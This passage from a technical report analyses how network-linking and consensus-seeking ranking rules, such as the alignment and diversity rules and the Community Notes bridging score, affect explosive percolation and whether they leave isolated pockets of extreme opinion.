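If k is the logarithm of N, however, this discontinuous transition looks gradual in any real network. For 3 billion people, the growth would take an increase in link density of about 0.03, ignoring a constant factor. Under the product rule, it would take an increase of about 0.001 if the trend in the 2009 simulations continued to that size. A rule with a mathematically discontinuous transition can therefore produce a more gradual merger on a real platform than a rule with a continuous one.

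Panagiotou, Spöhel and colleagues (2011) proved in *Explosive Percolation in Erdős-Rényi-Like Random Graph Processes* that a "half-restricted" rule produces a discontinuous jump even though it never compares candidate links. Each link joins a person drawn from the whole population to a person drawn from a fixed fraction of it, made up of those in the smallest clusters. If the fraction is one-half, a link can never join two clusters that both lie entirely in the half with the larger clusters. People in the largest clusters can never be drawn from the restricted fraction, so those clusters cannot merge with each other by chance, and the continuity theorem does not apply.

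This rule requires ranking the entire population by cluster size. Its proof also guarantees little at realistic sizes, because the bound on the number of links that the giant cluster needs involves four nested logarithms and exceeds N when N is 3 billion people. In Panagiotou and colleagues' simulations with 20 million nodes, the growth curves resemble those of the product rule, even though this rule's transition is discontinuous and the product rule's is continuous.

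A milder preference for small clusters may also be enough to produce a real jump. Manna and Chatterjee tested a rule that weights every possible link by the product of the two cluster sizes raised to a power α. Linking is random at α = 0 and favors small clusters when α is negative. They concluded that the transition is discontinuous when α is below −1/2. But they simulated this rule on random networks of at most 4,096 nodes, and researchers had already drawn wrong conclusions about the product rule from much larger simulations.

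### Rewiring away from large clusters

These rules all add links and leave them in place. *Discontinuous percolation via suppression of neighboring clusters in a network* (Cho, 2026) shows that a discontinuous jump can also arise if people keep moving their existing links away from large clusters. This requires neither a ranking of the whole network nor a number of candidates that grows with N.

Cho's network has two groups of equal size. In the main version, everyone has three possible partners in the other group, and a fraction p of the possible links are in use. Only people in the first group can move their links. One of them, chosen at random, drops all of their links, then reconnects to as many of their possible partners as before, starting with the one in the smallest cluster. This repeats until the size of the largest cluster settles.

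A person with one link then joins the giant cluster only if all three possible partners are in it. With two links, at least two partners must be in it, and with three links, at least one. Let P be the share of the first group in the giant cluster, and R the probability that a possible partner is connected to it through that partner's other links. Cho derives two equations:

R = 1 − (1 − pP)²

P = 3p(1 − p)²R³ + 3p²(1 − p)(3R² − 2R³) + p³[1 − (1 − R)³]

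The three terms of the second equation represent people with one, two and three links. When p is below about 0.623, the only solution is P = 0. At that value a second solution appears, with 33 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second in the giant cluster, or 41.7 percent of the whole network. A giant cluster this large can last because many people have too few partners outside it, but a much smaller one could not because people would move their links away from it. Cho's simulations of up to 64,000 nodes agree with the equations near the threshold.

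The threshold of 0.623 is the fraction of possible links in use, not the link density. With 1.5 possible links per person, it corresponds to a link density of about 0.93. If nobody moved links, the giant cluster would appear when half of the possible links were in use, at a density of 0.75. Avoiding large clusters therefore delays percolation here as well.

The continuity theorem does not cover this process, because one added link can prompt many people to move their own links. The number of people who move links stays finite below the threshold but grows without limit as p approaches the threshold. Each person compares only three possible partners, which is why Cho describes the rule as local, but each comparison depends on the size of a partner's entire cluster. A platform could calculate that size, but its users would rarely know it.

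## The 2019 model that predicts pockets of extremes

The two rules in the 2019 model select links by opinion, not by cluster size as in the selection rules described so far. Johnson and colleagues first modeled how a population divides, then simulated an algorithm that adds links to a population whose opinions are already in place. The prediction about pockets of extremes comes entirely from the second stage.

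### How the population divides

The first stage adapts a problem from the economist W. Brian Arthur, in which people decide whether to go to a bar that is only worth visiting when it isn't too full. In the model, N people each decide whether to pursue a benefit that only L of them can enjoy, where L is about half of N. They base their decisions on shared news, which they take at face value with probability p. If fewer than L people pursue the benefit, they win and the others lose, but if more than L pursue it, the others win.

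In the 2019 version, each win adds R points to a person's running score and each loss subtracts one. A person whose score falls too low moves to a new value of p, a little above or below the old one.

If R is 1 or more, the population's distribution becomes U-shaped, with most people near 0 or 1. One group nearly always follows the news and the other nearly always does the opposite, so the two groups rarely make the same choice. If R is below 1, the distribution is an inverted U, with most people near the middle.

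A version with three people and three possible opinions (0, 0.5 and 1) shows where the U-shape comes from. Of the 27 ways to arrange the people, twelve tie for the highest average payoff when R is 1: six with one person at each value, and six with two people at one extreme and one at the other. Across all twelve, each extreme has 15 occupants and the middle has 6. If the population spends equal time in each of these twelve arrangements, each extreme holds on average 2.5 times as many people as the middle.

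In the simulations, the shape did not depend on whether the news was true or whether different parts of the population received different news. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the nature of the competition, rather than misinformation or online bubbles, determines whether a population polarizes.

### How well the population model fits

The model's output resembles several sets of real data, including the two-peaked distribution of hard news on Facebook, the single-peaked distribution of soft news such as sports and entertainment, and voting in the US House of Representatives. Johnson and colleagues also collected more than 4 million messages from 218 Facebook groups and pages about Colombia's peace process. In those messages, as in a laboratory experiment, polarization rose, leveled off for a while and then rose again. The model reproduces this pattern.

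The match with Facebook's two distributions gives the model only limited support, because the model can produce either shape depending on R. Johnson and colleagues did not measure R for hard or soft news. They argue that hard news should have a higher R because it matters more to people's prospects. This is plausible, but the match depends on that assumption.

The 2019 paper also reports a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two samples by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Across 1,000 random samples of 100 values each, the average P-value was about 0.17, which the paper describes as a good fit. But with two samples of 100, the test normally detects a difference at the 5 percent level only if the gap is at least about 19 percentage points. If the model and the data had the same distribution, the P-values would average about 0.5, so an average of 0.17 suggests that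 the distributions differ, though each sample is too small to show it.

The paper acknowledges some of these weaknesses. It calls the link between the model and its real-world examples "ultimately an empirical question" and the limited benefit a "fictitious mechanism" for producing winners and losers.

The competition model could be entirely wrong without changing the prediction about algorithms, because the linking simulations start from the distributions that Facebook measured and keep opinions fixed. The prediction does depend on whether Facebook's figures describe a population of people. Those figures are scores for news stories, based on the 9 percent of American users who, according to Bakshy and colleagues, stated a political affiliation on their profiles.

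### The alignment and diversity rules

The simulated algorithm starts with no links. At each step it draws k people at random and scores every pair among them by similarity:

S = 1 − |p_i − p_j|,

where p_i and p_j are the two people's opinion values. The alignment rule links the pair with the highest S, and the diversity rule links the pair with the lowest. Suppose that the algorithm draws five people with opinions of 0.05, 0.30, 0.42, 0.60 and 0.95. The alignment rule links the people at 0.30 and 0.42, whose similarity is 0.88. The diversity rule links those at 0.05 and 0.95, whose similarity is 0.10.

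Both rules are the same as random linking when k = 2, because there is only one pair to choose, and when everyone has the same opinion. Johnson and colleagues tried a version that draws candidate links instead of people and found similar results.

### What the simulations found

Johnson and colleagues report that as links accumulate in their model, most people end up in one large cluster with an average opinion near 0.5, but small clusters with averages close to 0 or 1 remain outside it. This happened under the alignment rule with both starting distributions, and under the diversity rule with the hard-news distribution.

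They also report that these small clusters survive well beyond one link per person, and that the large cluster forms abruptly, in a way "akin to explosive percolation". The large cluster can be fragile. In one case it consisted of two camps joined by a single link, so breaking that link would have split the population in two.

The survival of small clusters is less informative than it seems, because random linking also leaves small clusters at these densities. Connecting everyone in a population of 1,000 takes about 3.5 random links per person.

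The plots also make it easy to overestimate the pockets, because they show the seven largest clusters at each stage. Once a giant cluster exists, the other six can be tiny. In a network of 1,000 people with 1.5 random links per person, the giant cluster would typically leave out about 50 people on their own, four pairs and perhaps one group of three.

The 2019 paper defines the "fraction of added links" as the number of added links divided by the number of possible links. That ratio cannot exceed 1, but the paper describes clusters that survive at values far above 1. The quantity must therefore be the number of links per person, which this report calls link density.

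The paper also attributes the fragile two-camp cluster to the diversity rule, but the plot it cites shows the alignment rule, and the caption describes the cluster under that rule. The caption makes more sense, because linking similar people builds up each camp separately, while the diversity rule puts most of its links between the camps.

### Larger simulations of the same rules

*Individual heterogeneity generating explosive system network dynamics* (Manrique and Johnson, 2018), a companion study, describes the linking rules in more detail. Manrique and Johnson simulated networks of 10,000 people with evenly spread opinions, sampled up to 30 people at each step, and averaged their measurements over 500 runs.

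The alignment rule delayed percolation beyond the usual 0.5 links per person, and the largest cluster then grew in large jumps. The diversity rule made percolation happen earlier and the growth smoother. These effects were stronger with larger samples.

Manrique and Johnson attribute the difference to how many suitable pairs are available. When opinions are evenly spread, similar pairs are common and can be anywhere on the opinion line. The alignment rule therefore builds small and mid-sized clusters all along the line, and these later merge, much like the powder keg of the product rule. Very dissimilar pairs are rarer and always involve people near the two ends. Under the diversity rule, those people soon belong to the same cluster, so many later links connect people already in it and don't merge any clusters.

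They also varied how polarized the population was, in single runs with 1,000 people and samples of ten. These runs used the alignment rule:

| Starting opinions | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strongly polarized | Large clusters formed near both ends and took longest to join |
| Mildly polarized | Large clusters formed near both ends, then joined through the moderates |
| Evenly spread | Clusters along the whole line merged around 0.5, and some extreme groups appeared afterwards |
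| Mostly moderate | Much the same, including the extreme groups |
| Nearly all moderate | One central cluster, with small groups at its edges |

At the limit of polarization, half the population is at 0 and half at 1. Any sample of three or more people then includes two with the same opinion, so the alignment rule can always link two people in the same camp. Each camp percolates like a separate random network, at the usual density of 0.5. The camps join only when no unlinked pairs remain within them, which for 1,000 people takes about 250 links per person.

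Manrique and Johnson tested the alignment rule against a network of 20,214 human proteins and the growth of pro-ISIS groups online. When the model used samples of eight and allowed links only between separate clusters, it roughly reproduced the growth of the three largest protein clusters, though less well before percolation than after it. The protein data are weak evidence about people because the links represent similarity between proteins, and the researchers added them in order from most to least similar.

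### The delay disappears in large networks

With a fixed sample size, the alignment rule cannot delay percolation in a sufficiently large network. The continuity theorem already rules out a sudden first appearance of the giant cluster. It applies to both opinion rules, which use only information fixed before the first link forms.

The two opinion rules use only opinions, which never change. Apart from rare repeats of an existing link, every new link is therefore an independent draw from the same set of odds, with some pairs more likely than others. Under the product rule, each link depends on the earlier ones because every choice is based on current cluster sizes.

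Mathematicians call such networks inhomogeneous random graphs. A giant cluster appears in them once people reached by following a link have, on average, at least one further link. Under random linking, this happens at a link density of 0.5. If some people tend to have more links than others, following links leads to those people more often, so the giant cluster appears at 0.5 or earlier. For the alignment rule, with evenly spread opinions and samples of ten, it appears between 0.49 and 0.5.

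The growth that follows is also no more abrupt. *The phase transition in inhomogeneous random graphs* proves that, measured relative to the threshold, the giant cluster initially grows fastest when all links are equally likely.

The delay in Manrique and Johnson's simulations must therefore come from the limited size of their networks. If k people have evenly spread opinions, the closest two are on average 1/(k² − 1) apart. For samples of 30, that is about 0.0011. In a population of 10,000 sorted by opinion, people that far apart are about 11 places from each other, so the network resembles a chain in which people link only to near neighbors. Clusters form as separate stretches of the chain, and two long stretches can stay separate until a single link joins them.

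In a population of 3 billion, the same rule would link people about 3.3 million places apart. Each person could then reach so many others that no part of the line would stay cut off by chance for long. To limit the typical distance to 11 places, the algorithm would have to compare about 16,000 people at every step, because the sample it needs grows roughly with the square root of the population.

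The simulation results are consistent with this. Manrique and Johnson found that the largest jump scales as a power of N, as it does under other explosive rules. Under the alignment rule, the largest jump reached an upper limit of about a third of the network only when the sample was a fixed fraction of the population. The continuity theorem does not apply in that case because the number of candidates grows with N.

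They trace the limit of one-third to the average distance between two random people, which is also one-third. It is hard to see why that distance matters, since the rule picks the closest pair in a sample, not a random pair. A simpler explanation is possible if the gaps that still separate stretches of the opinion line late in a run close in random order. The last gap then divides the line at a random point, and closing it adds an average of a quarter of the population to the largest cluster. Earlier mergers are sometimes bigger, and by a rough calculation the largest jump averages about one-third of the population.

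### Who the alignment rule leaves without links

A person without links is the smallest possible pocket, and such people are more likely to be at the ends of the opinion line. A sample of ten people with evenly spread opinions contains 45 pairs, nine of which include any given person. Away from the ends, each pair is about equally likely to be the closest, so a sampled person has a chance of about 9/45, or 20 percent, of getting the link. Someone at the very end of the line has possible partners on only one side, which halves their chance of having a very close neighbor and lowers their chance of getting the link to 1/9, or 11 percent.

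At a link density of 1.0, each person has been in ten samples on average. People in the middle then average about two links, and those at the very end about 1.1. The number of links per person roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so about 13 percent of people in the middle and 33 percent of those at the very end have no links.

The disadvantage affects only people very near the edge of the opinion range, because a person needs room on both sides only for a very close neighbor, typically about 0.01 away. The share without links falls to 15 percent at an opinion value of 0.02, and from 0.05 inward it is about the same as under random linking. When opinions are evenly spread, the alignment rule therefore isolates only slightly more people with extreme opinions than random linking does.

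The outcome changes if extreme opinions are rare. The closest pair in a sample is most likely to come from a crowded part of the opinion line, so people in sparse parts get fewer links. The table shows the share of people without links at a density of 1.0, with samples of ten. Manrique and Johnson used the "mostly moderate" population, in which the density of people at p is 6p(1 − p).

| Opinion value | Random linking | Alignment, evenly spread | Alignment, mostly moderate | Diversity, evenly spread |
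|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 33% | over 90% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 13% | 57% | 0.2% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 13% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 13% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.50 | 14% | 13% | 9% | 96% |

In the mostly moderate population, people within 0.1 of either end make up less than 6 percent of the total but about 18 percent of those without links. Extreme people should have the most trouble getting links in this kind of population, because few others resemble them. The soft-news distribution is also concentrated in the middle, yet Johnson and colleagues found it particularly surprising that the alignment rule left extreme clusters when they started from it.

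The same reasoning gives the opposite result for a U-shaped population. More people are near the ends than in the middle, so the alignment rule serves extreme people best and leaves moderates waiting. In a population with two humps, the rule serves people poorly if they are between the humps or beyond them.

Small clusters with more than one member add to the effect. Under random linking, the two opinions in a leftover pair are unrelated and tend to average out. If opinions are evenly spread, only 4 percent of such pairs have an average below 0.1 or above 0.9. Under the alignment rule, the two people nearly agree, so their average is about as extreme as their individual opinions, and about 20 percent of pairs fall in those ranges. The alignment rule may leave no more pairs than random linking does, but its pairs are about five times as likely to count as extreme pockets.

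In small networks, clusters at the ends can also last longer because they have neighbors on only one side. This may explain the extreme groups in Manrique and Johnson's run with evenly spread opinions. With 1,000 people and samples of ten, linked people were typically about ten places apart, so the network was close to a chain.

### Who the diversity rule leaves without links

The diversity rule always links the lowest and the highest opinion in the sample. With evenly spread opinions, a sampled person therefore gets the link with probability

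p^(k−1) + (1 − p)^(k−1),

which is the chance that everyone else in the sample is below them or that everyone else is above them. At the ends this probability is 1. At the center, with samples of ten, it is 0.4 percent.

People with extreme opinions therefore get many links and moderates almost none. Because links concentrate on a small part of the population, the giant cluster appears early, at about 0.19 links per person, but it absorbs everyone else slowly. At one link per person, about 47 percent of people, most of them moderates, still have no links, compared with 14 percent under random linking.

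This looks like the reverse of the published result that the diversity rule leaves extreme pockets. The difference comes partly from the starting distribution. If half of all people are at 0 and half at 1, nearly every link joins the two camps, and which person in each camp gets it is random. At a density of 1.0, about 14 percent of people have no links, just as under random linking, and all of them are extreme because everyone is. Johnson and colleagues report clusters close to 0 or 1 for every combination except the diversity rule with the soft-news distribution, and that exception also fits this explanation.

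The hard-news distribution is less polarized than that. It has a hump on each side, and the diversity rule should favor people on the outer slopes over those between the peaks. The leftover people should then have opinions nearer the middle than the humps are, yet the paper describes averages very close to 0 and 1. This may be because many simulated people had the same outermost opinion values, so chance decided which of them got links.

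### The cluster that merges is not the extreme one

The large cluster and the extreme pockets have different causes. When opinions start out evenly spread or mostly moderate, the cluster that grows abruptly draws people from all along the opinion line. The pockets do not merge or grow abruptly, and they disappear as more links are added. Even if the large cluster formed gradually, the few people with extreme opinions would still be among the last to join it under the alignment rule.

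The algorithm also doesn't increase the number of extreme pockets. Opinions stay fixed and everyone starts as a cluster of one, so that number is highest before the algorithm adds any links.

Starting with polarized opinions comes closest to producing an explosive percolation of extreme opinions. The alignment rule then builds a large cluster in each camp, with an average opinion near one end of the line. When a link joins the two clusters, the largest cluster can double in size at once, and its average moves to the middle although none of its members has changed opinion. This is the fragile cluster in the 2019 paper. The clusters that merge abruptly are extreme, but the merger connects the two sides and does not cut anyone off.

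The continuity theorem does not exclude such a late jump. Riordan and Warnke rule out later jumps only for rules that always have a reasonable chance of linking any two giant clusters, and the alignment rule may not meet that condition. Among any ten people on a line of length 1, at least two are within 1/9 of each other, so with samples of ten the rule never links people whose opinions differ by more than 1/9. If a stretch of the line wider than 1/9 is empty, the camps on either side of it never link.

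The jump needs a population with very few moderates, but not zero. Some moderates have to link the two camps, but if there are many, they connect the camps before either has grown large. On a platform with 3 billion users, even 1 percent is 30 million people, and Facebook's hard-news distribution dips in the middle but doesn't fall to zero. A late merger of two giant camps is therefore much easier to produce in a simulation of a thousand people than on a platform of that size.

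Johnson's group used the same ideas in other models. *Generalized Gelation Theory describes Human Online Aggregation in support of Extremism* (2017), a preprint from the same month as the original prediction, applies the two rules to gelation, the process by which small particles clump into one mass. *Shockwaves and turbulence across social media* (2022) also assumes that similar people join together, but it lets the population change over time and allows clusters to break up completely, as happens when a platform shuts down an extremist community. Links only accumulate in the 2019 model, so every pocket the algorithm can reach must eventually join the large cluster, whereas small clusters need not be temporary in a model where clusters can also break up.

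## What consensus-seeking rankings select, and whether it delays mergers

The alignment and diversity rules determine which two people get linked. Most consensus-seeking rankings built by platforms and researchers instead determine which posts or notes people see, and they don't use the size of anyone's cluster.

### The Community Notes score

Bridging-based ranking usually promotes what *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls "diverse approval", meaning approval from groups that normally disagree. *Bridging Systems* (2023) illustrates this with a feed that puts a post both parties like at the top and the most divisive post at the bottom.

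The best-known version is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Contributors write notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. The program began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and at first a note needed 84 percent of its ratings to be "helpful". It switched from vote counting to a bridging algorithm in early March 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026).

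Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the scoring model. A rating is 1 if a user finds a note helpful and 0 if not. The model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n,

where

- μ is the overall mean, or how readily raters in general call notes helpful
- i_u is the rater term, which is higher for lenient raters
- i_n is the note term, which is the note's helpfulness once leniency and viewpoint are accounted for
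- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note.

If the two viewpoint factors have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating, and if the signs differ, the product lowers it. The model does not use labels that identify raters as liberal or conservative. It estimates all the terms together from the ratings by minimizing the prediction errors plus a penalty on large terms.

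A note's status depends only on its note term. In the 2022 version, a note was "helpful" if its term was at least 0.40, "not helpful" if it was −0.08 or below, and otherwise needed more ratings. The penalty on the mean, rater and note terms was five times the penalty on the viewpoint factors, so the model used viewpoint to explain as much of the ratings as possible before using the other terms. A note therefore needed helpful ratings from people with a variety of viewpoints to score highly.

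The same calculation can score posts. Suppose that 100 equally lenient people rate two posts, that 80 of them have a viewpoint factor of +1 and 20 have −1, and that the overall mean is 0.20. Without the penalties, the results are:

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among the 80 raters at +1 | 90% | 70% |
| Approval among the 20 raters at −1 | 10% | 60% |
| Approval among all 100 | 74% | 68% |
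| Post's viewpoint factor | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Post's own term | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Post A wins a simple vote because most raters share its viewpoint. In the model, the viewpoint factor accounts for that advantage, so only Post B passes 0.40.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the note term is essentially an average of the ratings after removing leniency and viewpoint. Strong support in one camp can therefore make up for weak support in the other. A third post with 100 percent approval in the first camp and 35 percent in the second would score 0.475, ahead of Post B. A ranking that multiplied the two approval rates would put Post B first, by 0.42 to 0.35. Two rankings that both reward cross-group approval can thus differ in how much weight they give to one side's reluctance.

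In the Birdwatch data, most notes were highly polarized, but the notes with the highest and lowest note terms tended to have viewpoint factors near zero. Twitter users surveyed by Wojcik and colleagues in December 2021 found the notes this method selected more helpful than those from simpler methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. The method seems to find notes with broad appeal, but it gives each note a single score for everyone, whereas most recommenders estimate what each user will like.

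### Cross-group approval for ordinary posts

YouTube, TikTok and Meta have all started programs like Community Notes, according to Goyal and colleagues. Meta explains in *Community Notes* that it publishes a note only if people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. These programs attach context to posts and do not recommend people or groups.

X has tested a wider use of the method. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* reported in June 2025 that X was starting to use Community Notes to find posts that people agree on even though they usually disagree. When a post got early Likes, contributors with a range of viewpoints occasionally saw a prompt inviting them to rate it. X told users that the ratings would not affect a post's reach but might later help to spotlight such posts, according to Social Media Today. On July 24, 2025, the participants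 were still "a small, random group" of contributors, according to an announcement quoted in The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts*.

X's main feed instead ranks posts by predicted engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, which describes the code that X released in January 2026. A copy of the company's documentation, *x algorithm*, explains that the system estimates the probability of each kind of engagement and computes a weighted sum. In October 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, said that the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). These models would still predict what holds a user's attention.

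A bridging score based on ratings can't be computed until people rate the post, but a language model can predict who would approve. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment by Jonathan Stray and colleagues on Facebook, X and Reddit, included a "diverse approval" ranking that used such predictions. This ranking replaced every post about political or social issues with one that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find "valuable, interesting, and engaging". The rest of the feed stayed in nearly the same order. According to the paper, Meta had earlier used cross-group approval as a signal for comments.

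Researchers have also used language models to rank posts by users' own values. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a system that lets people reorder their feeds along 78 dimensions, such as wisdom and usefulness. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used a survey to set the weight of each value, then reordered posts from participants' own X feeds. Neither system seeks consensus by itself, because a user could pick values that happen to reduce division or values that mostly bring up posts from like-minded people.

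### Civility and constructiveness

Other rankings are based on how people write rather than on who approves. Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* describes a ranking that promotes posts and comments showing reasoning, compassion, respect and curiosity. Stray and colleagues tested this design too, using Google Jigsaw's Perspective API, which scores text for such qualities.

The public can use a similar ranking through MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that MySky had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026. The feed draws on posts from people the user follows, posts those people like, posts by authors or on topics the user has engaged with before, and popular posts from elsewhere on the network. MySky scores each post for constructiveness, raising the score for reasoning, personal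 experience, curiosity, compassion and respect, and lowering it for generalization, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity. It combines that score with predicted engagement, and users set the balance with sliders.

Tech and Social Cohesion stresses that anger and strong disagreement can be constructive, so a reasoned post from someone with an opinion value near 0 or 1 can outrank an abusive post from a moderate. The constructiveness score therefore gives no direct reason to expect more or fewer links between opposing sides. Its effect on clusters probably depends more on where MySky looks for posts. Popular posts from outside the user's network can introduce them to strangers, but posts from people they already follow create no new ties.

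MySky's longer-term plan comes closer to a rule for linking people. It aims to find groups who are talking past one another, then find people or content that can connect those "clusters". Clusters here are communities, which may already belong to one connected component. In that case, more links between them would matter socially but would not merge any components. The plan would speed up mergers if the communities were in separate components.

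### Which objectives hold back large clusters

The published accounts of these rankings do not report cluster sizes, so the comparison below is inferred from the percolation models. It assumes that people sometimes connect with those whose posts or profiles the platform shows them. A ranking could cause explosive percolation only if it slowed the growth of large clusters much more than that of small ones.

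| What the platform does | Does it hold back large clusters? | Likely effect on the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests similar people | Partly, when matches are very close or stay within existing circles | Later, but abrupt only under narrow conditions |
| Suggests dissimilar people | No | Early and smooth |
| Promotes content with cross-group approval | No | Early and smooth |
| Limits spread | Only if the limits tighten as clusters grow | Later in time, and usually no more abrupt |

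**Similar people.** Facebook's 2017 test of recommending "similar or related groups" is an example of this approach, as are most ordinary friend suggestions. Under the alignment rule, close matching delays mergers in small networks, but in large ones the delay disappears unless the rule compares very many people at each step. Commercial recommenders may compare that many. X's feed, for example, finds posts by strangers in what its documentation calls a "global corpus", a far larger pool than a random sample of ten.

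If such a system matched people on political opinion alone, the network could come to resemble the chain of near neighbors that produced large jumps in Manrique and Johnson's simulations. But most recommenders use many kinds of similarity. Two people at opposite ends of the opinion line may follow the same football team, and a link between them connects parts of the network that matching on politics would leave separate.

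Suggestions based on mutual friends delay the giant cluster without making its growth explosive. Two people with a friend in common are already in the same cluster, so linking them merges no clusters. If 60 percent of new links were of this kind and the rest were random, the giant cluster would appear at a link density of 1.25 instead of 0.5. It would also grow more slowly, needing a further rise in density of 0.25 (to 1.5) to reach 31 percent of people, compared with 0.1 (to 0.6) under random linking.

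X made a related change in July 2026, when it began showing people's posts more often to their "mutuals" (users who follow each other). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said this should help "clusters form around interests more easily" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*). Mutuals are already linked, so seeing more of each other's posts may strengthen a community but does not enlarge a cluster.

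A recommender that deliberately paired people with opposing opinions would act like the diversity rule, which makes the merger happen earlier and does nothing to slow the growth of large clusters.

**Cross-group approval.** Promoting widely approved posts resembles the diversity rule in two ways: it brings together people from different camps, and it concentrates links on a minority, in this case the authors of the promoted posts. A simple model shows the effect of that concentration. Let a share q of users write all the promoted posts, and let each new link join a random reader to a random promoted author. At link density t, each person follows t promoted authors on average, and each promoted author has t/q followers. Each step outward along the links then multiplies the number of people reached by an average of t(1 + 1/√q). The giant cluster appears when this factor passes 1, which happens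 at

t = √q/(1 + √q).

If everyone's posts get promoted, the threshold is 0.5, as under random linking. It falls to 0.24 if a tenth of users write the promoted posts, and to 0.09 if 1 percent do. Growth past the threshold is no more abrupt than under random linking, because each link is still drawn independently with fixed odds.

An engagement ranking that made a few authors famous would also lower the threshold. But if each camp had its own favorite authors, readers could still form two large clusters with few links between them. A post that both camps approve of gives its author readers on both sides, which connects the camps. Johnson and colleagues' model comes closest to an explosive merger of extreme clusters when two polarized camps grow separately and join late, and promoting posts that both camps approve of works against that arrangement.

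Slowing all new links equally does not change the percolation curve, because the curve depends on how many links exist, not on how quickly they arrive. If a platform halves the number of new links per day, the giant cluster appears later but still at a density of 0.5.

Caps on forwarding are a little more selective. Since 2019 WhatsApp has let users forward a message to no more than five chats at once, and since 2020 to only one if the message has already been forwarded many times. But forwarding mostly uses existing links, so the caps affect clusters only where a forwarded message would have led people to new contacts.

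Demotion usually reduces a post's visibility by a fixed percentage, which is too weak to build a powder keg. Suppose a platform cuts by 70 percent the chance that a link enlarges the largest cluster. For a cluster with a thousandth of the population, the chance falls from 0.2 to 0.06 percent. Comparing two candidate links under the simplified rule described earlier would lower it to 0.0004 percent. To have a similar effect, demotion would have to get stronger as clusters grow, the way people's reluctance to form new ties does in Friedman and Nishimura's model. A cut that applied equally to every cluster above some fixed size would resemble the bounded-size rules, which delay percolation without making it abrupt.

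X's code reportedly contains a 70 percent cut, though for a different purpose. According to Mick, a user who describes the public code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the cut would apply to posts by strangers that get more than seven reposts per 100 likes, but X has not switched it on. Because the trigger is a ratio, the cut could affect a post with a thousand readers as easily as one with a million.

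Removing group recommendations could come closest to real suppression. Joining a group connects a person to all of its members at once, so a platform that stopped recommending large groups but kept recommending small ones would mainly hold back large clusters. When Facebook stopped recommending political groups to American users before the 2020 election, it chose them by topic, not size. A cap on group size would not be enough either, because people belong to several groups, and shared members connect those groups into a larger cluster.

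### Whether broad approval leaves out people at the ends

Cross-group promotion may still produce pockets of extreme opinion, the other half of the prediction. A ranking based on broad approval gives little exposure to authors whom only one side likes. The "diverse approval" ranking in Stray and colleagues' experiment went furthest in limiting that exposure, since it replaced every post on political or social issues that failed its approval test. The test was based on what average Republicans and Democrats would value, so the preferences of people with more extreme views had no influence on the selection.

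People with unusual views may also lose influence over ratings. After a first round of scoring, the 2022 version of Community Notes dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional labels less than 66 percent of the time, along with those who had written poorly rated notes. These filters removed about half of all raters. Although they were meant to keep out low-quality raters, someone whose opinions are far from the other raters' would presumably fail them more often. Goyal and colleagues propose a gentler method, which weights raters by how well their ratings track note quality after adjusting for viewpoint, so a strongly partisan rater can still have a lot of influence.

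The simple model of promoted authors gives a rough idea of how less exposure could affect users with extreme opinions. If a tenth of users write the promoted posts and none of these authors hold extreme opinions, users who do hold them get links only by following others. At a link density of 1.0, about 37 percent of them would have no links, compared with 14 percent under random linking. Moderates who are never promoted would be just as likely to have no links, but some moderates would be promoted authors, who have about eleven links each.

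People left without an audience might then find one another through search, private groups or other platforms. They could also avoid the ranking. MySky is optional, and its users can turn down the weight on constructiveness, so the people it would affect most are probably the least likely to use it.

A cluster of such people stays separate, though, only if none of its members follows a promoted author, because a single link joins the whole cluster to the main one. At a density of 1.0, each person in the model follows one promoted author on average, and the chance that nobody in a group of ten follows any is less than 0.01 percent. If the group's members follow promoted authors only a tenth as often as other people do, the chance rises to 37 percent, but for a group of 100 with the same habits it is below 0.01 percent. Broad-approval ranking could therefore plausibly leave more isolated people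 and small groups at the ends, but a large cluster would stay separate only if its members ignored promoted authors almost entirely.

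## What happens in models when opinions respond to the feed

Johnson and colleagues kept opinions fixed while their algorithm added links, so it could only regroup people who already held extreme opinions. In other models, people change their opinions in response to the people they interact with, so a change in the feed can make them more or less extreme. Some models measure opinion from −1 to 1, where the two ends correspond to 0 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

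### Lowering disagreement by separating people

Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, modeled a platform that adjusts how much users see of each other in order to reduce disagreement. They started from the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which each person has an innate opinion s that never changes and an expressed opinion z that does. At each step, person i's expressed opinion becomes

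z_i = (s_i + Σ_j w_ij z_j) / (1 + Σ_j w_ij),

where w_ij is the weight of the link between i and j, or how much they interact. Someone with an innate opinion of 1 and two links of weight 1, to people who express 0 and −0.5, moves to (1 + 0 − 0.5)/3, or about 0.17. Contact in this model always pulls people together.

Chitra and Musco measure two quantities:

- **Polarization** is the sum, over all people, of the squared distance between a person's expressed opinion and the average. It is zero if everyone agrees and N, the number of people, if half are at each end.
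- **Disagreement** is the sum, over all links, of w_ij(z_i − z_j)². It counts only differences between people who interact.

Two opposite camps that never interact therefore have maximum polarization and no disagreement.

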